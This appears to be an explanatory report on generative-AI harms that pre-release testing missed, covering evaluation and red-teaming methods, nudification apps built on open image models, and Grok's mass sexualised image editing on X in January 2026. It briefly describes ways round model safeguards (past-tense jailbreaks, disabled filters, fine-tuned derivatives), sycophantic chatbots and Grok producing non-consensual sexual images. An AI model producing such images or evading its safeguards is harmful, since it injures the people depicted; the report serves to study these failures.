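# Harms from deployed generative AI that testing before release did not anticipate

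## How generative AI is tested before release

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, speech or video on request. Chatbots such as ChatGPT are the most familiar kind, and others include image generators and voice-cloning tools. Developers test this software before release, and the largest publish much of what they find. Yet several serious harms became widely known only after release. People used apps to turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes, and fraudsters used cloned voices. Some users grew dependent on chatbots they treated as friends or partners, and others were convinced of false things after very long conversations.

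The reasons testing missed these harms depend partly on what the testers were looking for and who controlled the software once it left the developer.

### From the developer to the user

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research survey with contributions from more than 100 experts, describes how developers train a generative model. During pre-training, the developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures or sound. An algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set the strengths of its internal connections, to reduce its mistakes. In post-training, the developer refines the resulting base model, for instance by rewarding answers that people prefer and penalising answers that they do not. At this stage, developers also train the model to refuse dangerous requests.

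A model such as GPT-5 is only one part of a product. ChatGPT, for example, combines several models with a chat window, web access and other software. Many products also include filters that block some requests and replies. Two products that contain the same model can therefore behave differently, so testing one does not establish how the other will behave.

The simplest way for a developer to release a model is through its own app or website, where it sets the filters, can monitor use and can withdraw a bad version. Many developers also sell access through an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies send requests to the model and build their own products, called wrapper apps, around it. The developer still runs the model and can cut a customer off, but the customer chooses the audience, designs the screen and writes the standing instructions that the model receives.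 A developer can also publish the model's weights. Anyone can download, run and alter an open-weight model, and a version that someone else has trained further or changed is called a derivative model. Bengio and colleagues point out that a developer cannot recall an open-weight model, and that users can remove its safeguards more easily and run it where nobody monitors them.

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) divides this range more finely, into six levels of access: fully closed, staged, hosted, API, downloadable and fully open. A single model can be offered at more than one level. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (2023), a study of the generative-AI supply chain, gives the example of Stable Diffusion, an image model that Stability AI offered both through its web application, DreamStudio, and as a direct download. A filter on the website does not affect downloaded copies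 of the model.

### The usual checks, in order

A large developer typically puts a new model through offline evaluations, red-teaming, trials by its own experts and finally a test on a small share of real users, though the details differ between companies and the stages overlap.

An offline evaluation is a fixed set of prompts or tasks that the developer runs on the model before release, without real users. Another language model often grades the replies, and the developer can compare the score with those of earlier versions. The list of such tests has grown long. A system card is a developer's published report on how it tested a model and what risks it found. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, runs to more than 200 pages and covers tests on topics from weapons and cyberattacks to child safety, self-harm, disordered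 eating and election integrity. Testers made harmful requests both in single messages and over conversations of several turns. The model gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models had, but it did about as well as its predecessor over several turns. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, which followed three weeks later, reports multi-turn results that were better than an earlier model's for conversations about biological weapons and worse for tracking and surveillance.

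Fixed tests are easy to repeat and good at showing whether a new version has got worse at something the developer already measures. They cannot reveal a problem that none of their prompts touches. A model may also score well and still be unreliable. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment that trained language models to sound warm or empathetic. The warmer models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories, validating false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice, but their scores on standard benchmarks stayed close to those of more reliable models.

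A model may also behave differently in a test than in use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models working as agents, carrying out long tasks with some independence. All six did worse in the safety tests than in comparable real situations, the reverse of the common worry that a model behaves well only while someone is watching. Telling an agent that it was under evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for changed the results substantially, and correct and incorrect descriptions of the purpose shifted them in opposite directions. The study covered agents rather than conversational companions, so it supports only a general caution that test scores can make a model look either safer or less safe than it is in use.

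In red-teaming, people or programs try to make the system misbehave and change their approach according to what they find. This can expose weaknesses that a fixed list of tests would miss. Much of the work is "jailbreaking", or finding a wording or sequence of requests that gets round the model's refusals. The results depend on who is on the team, their instructions, the number of attempts they make and the tools they can use. Bengio and colleagues warn that a team's failure to find a risk does not show that the risk is low.

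*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) objects that red-teaming exercises end as soon as harmful content appears, so they don't show whether or how anyone would use it, and that they rarely measure what the same person could have done with an ordinary web search. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) says that many exercises concentrate on the model and neglect the wider product around it, and that most testing is still in English. Researchers disagree about how much red-teaming can show. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) cites one group who studied a public red-teaming challenge at the 2023 DEF CON hacker conference and argued that the practice "cannot effectively assess and mitigate" the harms that arise once AI is in use. According to the same paper, Anthropic takes the milder position that red-teaming is a qualitative method that can prepare the way for automated, quantitative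 tests. The objection is strongest for harms that don't come from any single reply. A red-teamer who obtains instructions for a weapon knows that the attempt has succeeded, but it is much less clear what would count as success for someone trying to find out whether a chatbot makes people lonelier.

In expert trials, members of the developer's staff spend time with the candidate model and judge how it behaves. They can notice a change of tone that no metric tracks, but their impressions are hard to weigh against numerical scores. They are also unusual users, because they know what the software is, they are using it at work, and few of them will talk to it late at night because they have nobody else.

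The last check is the A/B test, in which the developer gives the new version to a small share of users and compares their behaviour and ratings with everyone else's. It is the first check to involve real people using the product for their own purposes. The developer sees which version they prefer, how often they give a thumbs-up and how much they use the product. It does not see what happens to them afterwards, and a conversation that is bad for a person will still raise these figures if the person enjoys it. A short trial on a small group is also likely to miss rare harms. A developer that only publishes weights has no users of its own, so it cannot run this test.

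### How a threat model sets the test list

Developers cannot test for everything, so they start with a threat model, which is a written account of who might cause what harm with a system, and how. For example, it might describe a malicious user who asks a chatbot for instructions for making a dangerous chemical. This description largely determines the tests. Testers write a set of such requests, put them to the model and count how often it refuses. They add harmless chemistry questions to check that the model does not refuse those too. Red-teamers then try to get the same instructions by disguising the request. The developer can decide not to release a model whose refusal rate is below a certain figure.

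A good deal of safety testing has focused on malicious use and severe risks. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) described the safety tests that could block a launch as "mostly focused on direct harms performed by a malicious user". (Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of truth or of the user's interest.) Most of the company frameworks for handling severe risks that Bengio and colleagues reviewed concentrate on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, on cyberattacks and on models acting autonomously; a minority also cover child sexual exploitation or large-scale discrimination. This priority is defensible, since a single failure in one of these areas could hurt a great many people. It is still visible in OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its model GPT-6 Astra, which opens with cyberattack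 capability and goes on to jailbreaks, alignment and monitoring. Its last point concerns difficult requests, some of which the company drew from real use. Real use is a sensible source of test material, but it can reveal a problem only after users have met it.

A lonely person who asks a chatbot for affection is not malicious and breaks no rule, so the model has nothing to refuse. Each reply may look kind to a grader who reads it in isolation. Any harm would develop over weeks, as the conversations replace sleep or friends, and a test of a few turns ends too early to detect it. Longer tests usually need a simulated user, who may not react as a person would. Anthropic classed one result for Claude Mythos 5.1, on running influence campaigns, as inconclusive partly because the test measured the effect on simulated targets rather than people.

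Other harms fall on people who never use the system. This is also true of weapons, but the danger is usually clear from a request for help with a weapon. A request to alter a photograph or read a script in a particular voice can look the same whether or not the person depicted or imitated agreed to it. The user may rate the result highly, while that person has no way to give feedback. Bengio and colleagues treat non-consensual intimate images as an ordinary market failure, in which the harm falls on the victims rather than the developer, so the developer has less reason to spend money on prevention.

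Harm can also come through a product that the developer did not make. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests better with the safety instructions that accompany every conversation on the company's website than without them. A wrapper app may give the model quite different instructions, such as to play a devoted girlfriend, and someone who builds a derivative model can train it to stop refusing harmful requests. The original developer cannot test every combination in advance. Bengio and colleagues similarly argue that general-purpose models are used in so many sectors that developers and regulators struggle to keep track of the applications, let alone test them all before release.

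### Four ways to miss a harm

To say that testing "missed" a harm leaves open what went wrong, and the remedy depends on the answer.

Testing sometimes misses a harm because nobody thought of it. Bengio and colleagues count this among the basic limits of testing before release, because the possible uses are too varied for anyone to anticipate every failure. They mention the discovery that putting a harmful request into the past tense could be enough to get around a model's safety training. However, it is hard to prove that nobody anticipated a harm, because one forgotten paper or internal memo would show that someone did.

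In other cases somebody foresaw the harm but the developer did not test for it. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in 2025, it stated that it was still working on better tests for conversations with people in mental or emotional distress. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (October 2025) reported the results of two new tests. One covered emotional reliance, meaning attachment to a chatbot that displaces a person's relationships, duties or wellbeing. The other covered conversations in which the user showed signs of delusion, psychosis or mania. Neither test existed when OpenAI released the 15 August version of the model, so the company ran them on it afterwards. An automated grader found about 51% of that version's replies acceptable on emotional reliance and about 27% on mental health, compared with about 98% and 93% for an updated version of 3 October. OpenAI had built both tests around cases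 that its models handled badly, so the low scores do not describe ordinary use, but they show that a released model can have a lot of room for improvement on a problem its developer already knew about.

A developer can also identify a harm but test for it poorly. For example, asking a chatbot a single question about a conspiracy theory is a poor way to test whether it will feed a user's false beliefs over many days. Passing that test may do more damage than no test at all, because the developer then considers the matter settled. Finally, the people in charge may overrule a warning, as happened when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 although some of its expert testers felt that something was slightly off. Better tests alone would not prevent this, because it also depends on who can stop a launch and on what evidence.

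One case can involve several of these failures, and it matters who knew what. A prediction in an academic journal shows that a harm was foreseeable, but the team preparing the release may not have read it.

### Recognition time

Recognition time is the time from release to a stated milestone. Useful milestones are the first public report of the harm, the developer's acknowledgement of it, and the first routine test or binding rule that addresses it. These can be years apart, so a recognition time means little without its milestone. For example, a newspaper may describe the first victims within weeks, while a law takes several years.

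The length of the delay also depends on the starting date. In the GPT-5.1 system card of November 2025, OpenAI stated that tests for emotional reliance and for signs of delusion, psychosis or mania were now part of its baseline checks before release. That was about three months after the August version of GPT-5 and about three years after the launch of ChatGPT. The longer figure is the better guide to how long people had been able to become emotionally reliant on the product. For wrapper apps and derivative models, the delay can be counted from the release of the original model or of the later product, and that choice determines whether the figure describes the model developer's delay or the app maker's.

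## Nudification apps built on open image models

In June 2019 an anonymous programmer began selling DeepNude, a program that turned a photograph of a clothed woman into a fake nude. It worked only on women's bodies because the programmer had trained it only on them, according to *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026), the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's survey of the market that has grown since. The programmer withdrew DeepNude within days of the first press report, but copies kept circulating.

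Nudification apps turn a photo of a clothed person into a fake nude or sexual image. DeepNude's maker had to train a model to do this, but people who build such apps now seldom need to. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found that they typically build on general-purpose image models that anyone can download, such as Stable Diffusion or Flux. The harm therefore arises mostly in derivative models and wrapper apps, where the company that trained the original model doesn't see it. A model repository, an app maker, a payment firm and an app store may stand between that company and the victim, and each has some chance to test for the harm or block it.

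### What Stable Diffusion's developers forbade

Stability AI released the weights of Stable Diffusion in August 2022 with a model card, a short document describing a model's intended uses and known limits. The card's list of misuses included "Impersonating individuals without their consent" and "Sexual content without consent of the people who might see it". The second item concerns the viewer's consent, so only the first could protect the person in the picture. The developers had copied the list from the card of DALL-E Mini, an earlier image generator that was unlikely to produce convincing fake nudes because it badly distorted faces.

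The licence, CreativeML Open RAIL-M, made some of this contractual. Users agreed not to use the model "to defame, disparage or otherwise harass others", and anyone who passed on an altered version had to pass on the same restrictions. But Stability AI was unlikely to learn of a breach by someone running the model on their own computer.

There was also a technical safeguard, a separate program called a "safety checker" that compared each finished picture with a hidden list of sexual concepts and blocked the matches. The model card warned that the training data contained adult material and recommended running the model with this filter, but anyone with a downloaded copy could switch it off.

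The evaluation results on the card compared the image quality of successive versions of the model on 10,000 random captions. The card included no figure for how often the model would produce a sexual picture of a real person, or for how reliably the checker would catch one.

Outsiders noticed the problem almost at once. In his August 2022 article *Deepfakes for all*, Kyle Wiggers of TechCrunch reported that users of the message board 4chan, where Stable Diffusion had leaked early, were already sharing generated nude images of celebrities. In September, Anna Eshoo, a member of the US House of Representatives, complained to the White House that people had used the model to make pornography, some of it showing real people. She urged officials to act on the release of unsafe models. By then the weights had been public for about a month and could not be recalled.

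### What open weights changed

Besides removing the filter, users could teach the model new things, and a technique called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, reduced the computing resources this required. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts all of a model's weights, whereas LoRA leaves them unchanged and trains a small correction that is added to them. If a layer's weights form a table *W* with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, full fine-tuning adjusts a million numbers. LoRA learns two smaller tables, *B* and *A*, and uses *W* + *BA* in place of *W*. If *B* has 8 columns and *A* has 8 rows, they hold only 16,000 numbers in total. The result is a small file that other people can download and use with their own copy of the model.

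Artists use such files to give the model a particular style, and businesses can use them to depict a product. The same technique can teach a model to reproduce a named person's face from a small set of photographs, without that person's knowledge.

Using an add-on file takes some technical interest, but a website can run the model, the add-ons and any other software on its own servers, so the visitor only has to upload a photograph and press a button. DeepNude also worked at the press of a button, but open models allowed hundreds of operators to offer the same service without training anything from scratch. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* dates the change to 2023, when general-purpose models made it easy for anybody with an internet connection and a single photo to target any woman. Many of the people affected have been schoolchildren. *Dual-Use AI Face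 Swap Apps Are Mostly Unsafe* (Daffalla, Chao and Zeng, 2026) cites a count by WIRED and Indicator of publicly reported incidents at 90 schools since 2023, involving more than 600 students.

### The repositories

Civitai and Hugging Face are websites where people share models. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, examined both to find out how many shared models depict real people. For ethical reasons they generated no images and relied on the models' names, descriptions and tags. On Civitai they found 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity", nearly all of which appeared to be for making photorealistic pictures of an identifiable person. Four in five were LoRA add-ons. Users had downloaded them 14.9 million times since the site opened in November 2022.

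The study's most quoted figure, that 96% of these models target women, comes from a smaller set. Hawkins and colleagues manually reviewed about 15,000 variants of Stable Diffusion and Flux, identified 2,083 that depicted real people, and inferred each subject's gender from their name. The pattern was similar in the larger collection, where 97 of the 100 most downloaded "Celebrity" models depicted a woman. The "Celebrity" label was used loosely, since one of the people depicted had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

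It is less clear how many of the models were meant for sexual pictures. About 14.5% were tagged "sexy", and well under 1% were tagged "nude". Hawkins and colleagues suspect that uploaders avoided explicit words to stay within the site's rules, which is plausible because several descriptions hinted at sexual uses in other ways. Tags cannot show what people did with the models, though, and downloads are a poor measure of how many images people made, because one model can produce any number of them.

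Hugging Face prohibited content published without the explicit consent of the people shown, but the researchers found no mention of consent on any of the model pages they examined. Civitai prohibited suggestive depictions of real people, but its policy mainly concerned the pictures displayed on the site and did not clearly prohibit models that could make them. Civitai did have a clear rule about photorealistic pictures of minors and enforced it, and the researchers found no models designed to produce them, which suggests that a repository can keep a category of model off its site if it decides to.

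Civitai later banned all models of real people, under pressure from payment processors. Users then uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. When Transformer sent Hugging Face links to models it was covering in *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, the company removed only some of them.

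Hugging Face also lets users run models on its own servers, through demonstrations called Spaces. In June 2026, the European non-profit AI Forensics tested the models behind the most prominent image-editing Spaces by giving each one an AI-generated picture of a woman and a plainly worded request to undress her (*Unmoderated by Design*, 2026). Seven of the top nine complied. Stan (2026) reports in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* that Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT refuse such requests. Only 3% of the Spaces that AI Forensics audited showed any sign of checking the images they produced.

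To learn what people were asking for, the researchers also put up a decoy image editor that recorded requests but generated nothing. Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes* reports that it collected 1,081 requests within a week, although nothing marked it as a tool for adult content. About 73% of the requests were sexual. Of those, 83% were to undress or otherwise sexualise a person, and nearly all the targets were women. AI Forensics' figures for the share aimed at children range from 4.5% to 6.7%. One week of requests to a decoy does not represent all use of Hugging Face, since people looking for fake nudes may try every new image editor they find, but it does show how quickly they will find a tool that nobody has advertised to them.

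Of the requests for non-consensual intimate images, 96% concerned people who were not public figures. This population differs from the one on Civitai, and the technology probably explains much of the difference. An add-on that depicts one person attracts downloads only if many people want pictures of her, but an image editor works on any photograph, including one of a classmate or a former girlfriend.

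In *Automated Detection of NCII Capability*, Bouchaud and Faddoul describe a system they built that sends a test picture to a Space and checks whether the result is sexual and still shows the same face. They were replying to the argument that Hugging Face could not have run the same test itself because Spaces contain arbitrary code written by users. They point out that 83% of the 55 most popular image-editing Spaces rely on a common framework that usually allows automatic queries. In August 2026 their system found several Spaces that would undress people. They acknowledge that it cannot detect sexual pictures of a celebrity generated from a name instead of a photograph, and that a standard nudity detector misses degrading pictures in which the person is clothed. Even so, this two-page note from a small non-profit is fairly good evidence that a company of Hugging Face's size could have been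 testing for this routinely.

### Websites and payment firms

Most people who want a fake nude can use a website and don't need to visit a repository. In 2023 Graphika, a company that analyses online networks, studied 34 providers of such images and found that their websites had more than 24 million unique visitors in one month. Spam links to these services on Reddit, X and other platforms had increased by more than 2,000% since the start of that year. When the Institute for Strategic Dialogue searched for similar sites in March 2026, it found 181, which together averaged 40.1 million unique visitors a month.

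These totals cannot be used to calculate a growth rate, because the two studies chose their sites differently and a person who visits three sites may be counted three times. They do suggest that the market has spread out, since the average site in the 2026 survey had about a third as many visitors as the average provider in 2023. There are fewer independent businesses than sites, and an operator with several sites loses little when one disappears. The Institute examined 28 busy sites more closely and used shared icons, servers and email addresses to identify at least a dozen groups of sites under common control.

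The site operators are best placed to prevent the harm but have the least reason to, because they sell the images that cause it. Some charge as little as a dollar a picture. Of the 163 sites that people in the United Kingdom could reach, only two checked that visitors were adults. Many general-purpose image editors also appeared in online lists of the "best" undressing tools. Their makers did not advertise them for that use, but had not put in a safeguard to prevent it.

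Payment firms can pressure an operator without testing any software, as they did with Civitai, but Civitai wanted to keep taking ordinary card payments. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found Square's name or branding on 39 of the 181 sites and PayPal's on 20, but did not check whether either could take a payment there. On the sites it studied closely, what looked like a normal card payment often went through a cryptocurrency intermediary, which makes it harder for a card company to identify the seller and cut it off. The Institute saw no evidence that the mainstream payment firms knew what they were helping to sell.

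### The app stores

Apple and Google review apps before allowing them into their stores, and this is the only point in the chain where someone routinely inspects the finished product. Daffalla and colleagues tested how well this review works for face-swap apps, which put one person's face on another person's body. They collected 420 apps from the two stores and could test 155. Most of the others lacked the face-swap feature, had disappeared or did not work. The researchers tried to put a clothed person's face on a nude body, using four pairs of AI-generated images that varied in sex and skin tone. They did not try to trick the apps.

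In 109 of the 155 apps, all four attempts succeeded. Another 30 apps refused every time. The remaining 16 let some pairs through, and eight of those did so only for images of people with dark skin. Popular apps were no safer than obscure ones. None of the 155 advertised itself as a nudification app, so a reviewer who read only the descriptions would have found nothing wrong.

In Apple's store, 80% of the apps failed all four tests, compared with 59% in Google's. Daffalla and colleagues suggest that this may be because Google already required apps with generative AI to block prohibited content, while Apple had no specific rule of that kind. If so, the rule helped a good deal, but most of the face-swap apps in Google's store still had no working safeguard.

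Apple and Google did act against nudification apps during 2026. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found the apps easily in both stores in March, but by June the same searches no longer returned them. In October, the Tech Transparency Project, which investigates large technology companies, published *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids to Access Nudify* (2026). The group created four accounts for an imaginary 13-year-old boy, two in each store, and turned on parental controls for one account in each store. It searched for 14 terms and tested the first 15 apps that each search returned, using AI-generated pictures of women. Both stores blocked several explicit terms, including "nudify", but searches for ordinary terms still led to apps that would undress the woman in the picture or put her into a sexual image or video. The accounts could download dozens of these apps, with or without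 parental controls, partly because both stores base their age ratings on what developers say about their own apps.

The Tech Transparency Project identified 135 such apps in all, with 5.5 billion downloads and $3.9 billion in revenue. Those totals cover each app's lifetime downloads and revenue, whatever people used it for. The search terms included "AI photo editor" and "AI video generator", so many of the 135 are probably general tools that most customers use for something else. *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store* (Gangwar, 2026) gives the comparable totals from earlier in the year as 483 million downloads and $122 million in revenue for about 38 apps. Much of the elevenfold increase in downloads must come from including more apps, and more general ones. The totals are therefore a poor measure of how many fake nudes people made, though the test accounts are sound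 evidence that a child could get these apps.

Apple changed its rules three days after the group asked it for comment. The new guidelines explicitly prohibit apps that generate non-consensual intimate images and tighten an existing rule against hidden or undocumented features.

Hidden features were the harder problem. In early November WIRED reported on a network of more than 400 apps and websites that AI Forensics had traced. According to Gangwar, the apps posed as tools for language lessons, workouts or pet photos, and contacted a server that determined what each user saw. Someone who installed one of them directly from the store got an ordinary photo editor, but someone who arrived through a sexual advertisement on Meta's platforms could get the nudification tool. The researchers found 444 app records, of which 27 were still in Google's store and 21 in Apple's on 11 September, according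 to the Taiwanese news report *日常AI工具暗藏性深偽功能 研究揭廣告與商店審核漏洞* (林, 2026). They also matched more than 84,000 advertisements since January to the network. Meta had promised in June 2025 to crack down on such advertising, yet it ran more than 25,000 advertisements for nudification tools that year, according to Indicator's *Meta is still running thousands of ads for AI nudifiers*.

AppleInsider's *Hundreds of AI apps were part of a network* (2026) reports that Apple removed 19 of the apps. Apple said that the apps had followed the rules when it reviewed them, and that the developers had later replaced the web content the apps displayed. That may well be true, and it shows a weakness of reviewing an app only once, since the developer can change it after approval. To catch the change, Apple would have had to test the apps again after approving them, and to reach them through the advertisements as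 a customer would.

### American law

The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, including images made with AI. Since May 2026, online platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. Because the law is aimed at publication, a man who makes a fake nude of a colleague and keeps it to himself does not break it, and neither does the company that sold him the picture. Daffalla and colleagues conclude that American law offers few ways to restrict the software itself, which leaves much of that task to Apple and Google. *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* (2025) compares technical guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency, with the open face-swap models and nearly 200 nudification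 programs then in circulation, and finds similar limits in the guidance. The European Union and the United Kingdom have moved towards banning the tools.

In August 2024 San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of 16 nudification websites, which together had received more than 200 million visits in the first half of that year. The city relied mainly on California's law against unfair business practices, so it did not have to wait for a statute about AI. One operator settled in 2025. Such a lawsuit needs a defendant, though, and the Institute for Strategic Dialogue found that about 80% of the 181 sites it studied hid their ownership in the public register of web addresses. One of the busiest sites had companies registered in England and Belize and terms of service governed by Estonian law.

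### The case for open release

None of this shows that Stability AI should have kept its model closed. People use open image models in animation, architecture, education and advertising, and can run them privately on their own machines and adapt them to purposes the developer never considered. In the sample that Hawkins and colleagues labelled by hand, 7.3% of the Stable Diffusion variants depicted real people and 3.7% had openly sexual titles. Even allowing for uploaders who disguised their intentions, most variants seem to have been made for other purposes. Fake nudes also existed before 2022, as DeepNude shows, and a closed model can produce them when its owner permits it, as xAI's Grok did in January 2026.

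But the proportion of harmful uses depends on the model and can rise quickly. Black Forest Labs released Flux in August 2024, two years after Stable Diffusion, when the misuse of open image models was widely known. In the same study, 29% of Flux variants depicted real people, and the share was 44% among the new Flux LoRA files that users uploaded to Civitai in December 2024. The harms also fall on people who gain nothing from the model's openness and had no say in its release.

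Developers also had the option of releasing a model openly after removing sexual images from its training data. This makes the model worse at generating nudity, and users can't switch it off as they can a separate filter. Stability AI did this for Stable Diffusion 2.0 in November 2022. The protection is incomplete, because users can train a model on the missing material, and Hawkins and colleagues accept that developers of open models cannot entirely prevent deepfakes. But it would have made every later step harder for the people who build nudification apps. It had to be done before the first release to be of much use, because users can keep using older versions. When Hawkins and colleagues were writing, more than two years after the release of version 2.0, users were still downloading version 1.5 from Hugging Face more than three million times a month.

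## Grok's image editing on X in January 2026

Stability AI lost control of Stable Diffusion when it published the weights. At the end of 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was in the opposite position. It made the chatbot Grok, ran it on its own servers and owned X, the social network where Grok had a public account. A user could reply to a stranger's photo and ask Grok to alter it, and Grok would post the result underneath for everyone to see. xAI could watch this happening and could switch the feature off. (The company has since renamed itself SpaceX Super Intelligence.)

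### An earlier warning

The harm was public knowledge well before January 2026. On 6 May 2025, Maiberg (2025) reported in *Elon Musk's Grok AI Will 'Remove Her Clothes' In Public, On X* that people were using Grok to undress women in photos. Newcombe, writing for Gizmodo, reported that Grok refused to make anyone fully nude but would put a woman in lingerie or a bikini. Later that month, Digital Camera World's *Remove her clothes* noted that Grok had begun to refuse such requests after the first report. The company was therefore able to block at least the most obvious requests.

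In August 2025, xAI added a "Spicy Mode" to Grok's website, which let users generate adult content, including full nudity. Some xAI workers told Business Insider that they had come across AI-generated child sexual abuse material (CSAM).

### What xAI had published about its safeguards

xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), dated 17 November, is a fair guide to what the company was testing six weeks before the episode. It lists filters for several kinds of request, including requests for CSAM, but gives the filters' results only for biology and chemistry. They missed 3% of restricted biology questions and none of the chemistry ones, or 20% and 12% when testers added text meant to get round the filter. xAI also put several thousand prohibited requests to the model, which answered between 5% and 7% of them. The card does not break these requests down by type of harm, and it reports no test of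 image editing. The policy behind them was to refuse requests with "a clear intent to violate the law". A request to put a stranger in a bikini may show no such intent, so a model could follow this policy and still comply.

xAI (2025) updated its framework for managing AI risks on 30 December, just as the abuse was spreading. The framework deals mainly with weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI, and never mentions intimate images. That omission alone proves little, because the company wrote the document to comply with a Californian law on catastrophic risks, such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. But xAI also stated in it that it monitored the public's use of Grok on X and responded rapidly to risks there.

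xAI had signed the safety chapter of the European Union's voluntary code for general-purpose AI, which lists child sexual abuse material (CSAM) and non-consensual intimate images among the risks to identify (AI Forensics, *AI-generated Image Abuse*, 2026). X also had a legal duty under the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks that their services create. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three annual risk reports had assessed Grok, and that X had classed the spread of CSAM as a "low risk item". She also cites a press report that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

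It is not publicly known whether xAI tested the image editor before offering it to everyone, or whether anyone in the company objected to the launch.

### From launch to restriction

According to The Independent, requests to undress people increased during December, and on 29 December X gave users a feature for altering real photos. The best-known early case was a sexualised picture of two girls, apparently aged between 12 and 16, that Grok reportedly posted on 28 December. Grok's account posted a widely read apology for the picture, which Grok had generated because a user asked for it, while xAI itself had been silent for days, as Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026) pointed out. The apology's statement that xAI was reviewing the matter was therefore not evidence of a review.

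On 31 December, Musk shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini. A New York Times investigation found that Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before this and more than 4.4 million in the nine days after (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026, *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*).

X first responded officially on 3 January, when its safety account warned that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026) noted that the statement contained no apology for how Grok worked. On 6 January X's head of product, Nikita Bier, announced that a four-day surge in traffic had brought the highest engagement in the company's history, but he did not mention the images. The feature would have looked successful to anyone judging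 it by usage, which did not reflect the harm to the women in the photographs because they were not the ones using it.

On 8 or 9 January (reports differ, perhaps because of time zones), X limited image generation to paying users. About a week later, it announced that Grok's account would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, whether or not the user paid.

### How many images

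The two main estimates cover nearly the same days. Conger and colleagues classified 525,000 images that Grok posted from 1 to 7 January, using one AI model to detect women and another to detect sexual content, and reporters checked a selection by hand. They concluded that at least 41% of the posts, or 1.8 million over the nine days, were probably sexualised images of women.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that Musk had unsuccessfully sued in 2023, drew a random sample of 20,000 images from the 4.6 million that Grok made between 29 December and 8 January. An AI-assisted analysis classed 12,995 of them as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. That is 65% of the sample, which implies about three million of all the images Grok made in that period. This estimate is higher than the newspaper's partly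 because it includes men and children. The Center's estimate for women alone was almost two million, close to the newspaper's.

With a random sample of that size, the sampling error on the 65% should be less than one percentage point. The definition of "sexualised" matters much more, because the Center included anyone in underwear or swimwear, and some users were making jokes about men like Musk. The figure for children is less precise. The Center found 101 sexualised images of apparent children in its sample and extrapolated to about 23,000. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, and possible mistakes in judging age from a picture add to the uncertainty.

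For *Grok Unleashed*, an independent count for AI Forensics, Bouchaud (2026) collected 20,000 images from 25 December to 1 January without selecting for content, though he did not claim the set was complete or representative. Google's Gemini model classed 53% of the images as showing people in minimal clothing, and a manual check of 100 images was consistent with this. It classed 2% as showing someone aged 18 or under, but most of those were not sexualised. Bouchaud reviewed that 2% himself and found 30 images of girls or young women in minimal clothing, or 0.15% of his collection, compared with 0.5% of the Center's sample. The difference may come from the dates, the definitions or the judgement of age, and it is a good reason to treat 23,000 as a rough figure. Vergnolle's "at least" 23,000 CSAM images is too strong.

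None of these studies measured consent. In Bouchaud's data, 95% of the messages that called on Grok were replies, nearly all to someone else's post, so consent was probably missing in most cases. Sherman (2026), in *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps*, writes of 3.5 million people, but the totals count images, and one person could appear in many of them.

Estimates from the first days were mostly too low. Indicator reported that on 31 December the detection company Copyleaks saw about one non-consensual sexualised image a minute in the part of the stream it was watching. Daffalla and colleagues cite an estimated peak of 6,700 an hour, but 1.8 million images in nine days averages more than 8,000 an hour.

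### What each restriction left open

Limiting the tool to paying users sharply cut the number of images but still let those users make them. AI Forensics found that verified accounts had made 22% of the images before the change and virtually all of them afterwards. Common Sense Media, a non-profit that rates technology for families, condemned X for putting the feature behind a paywall instead of removing it. By 13 and 14 January, the share of images in AI Forensics' sample that showed people in minimal clothing had fallen below 10%, so X must have tightened some safeguards before it announced the wider ban.

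That ban applied to Grok's account on X. Conger and colleagues found that the account now mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still produced images of women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Grok's own app and website continued to make sexual content in private, where outsiders could not count it. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* reports that X also promised to stop users generating pictures of real people in revealing clothing, but only in places where such pictures are illegal. On 20 January, AI Forensics could still get sexualised images of people from Grok.

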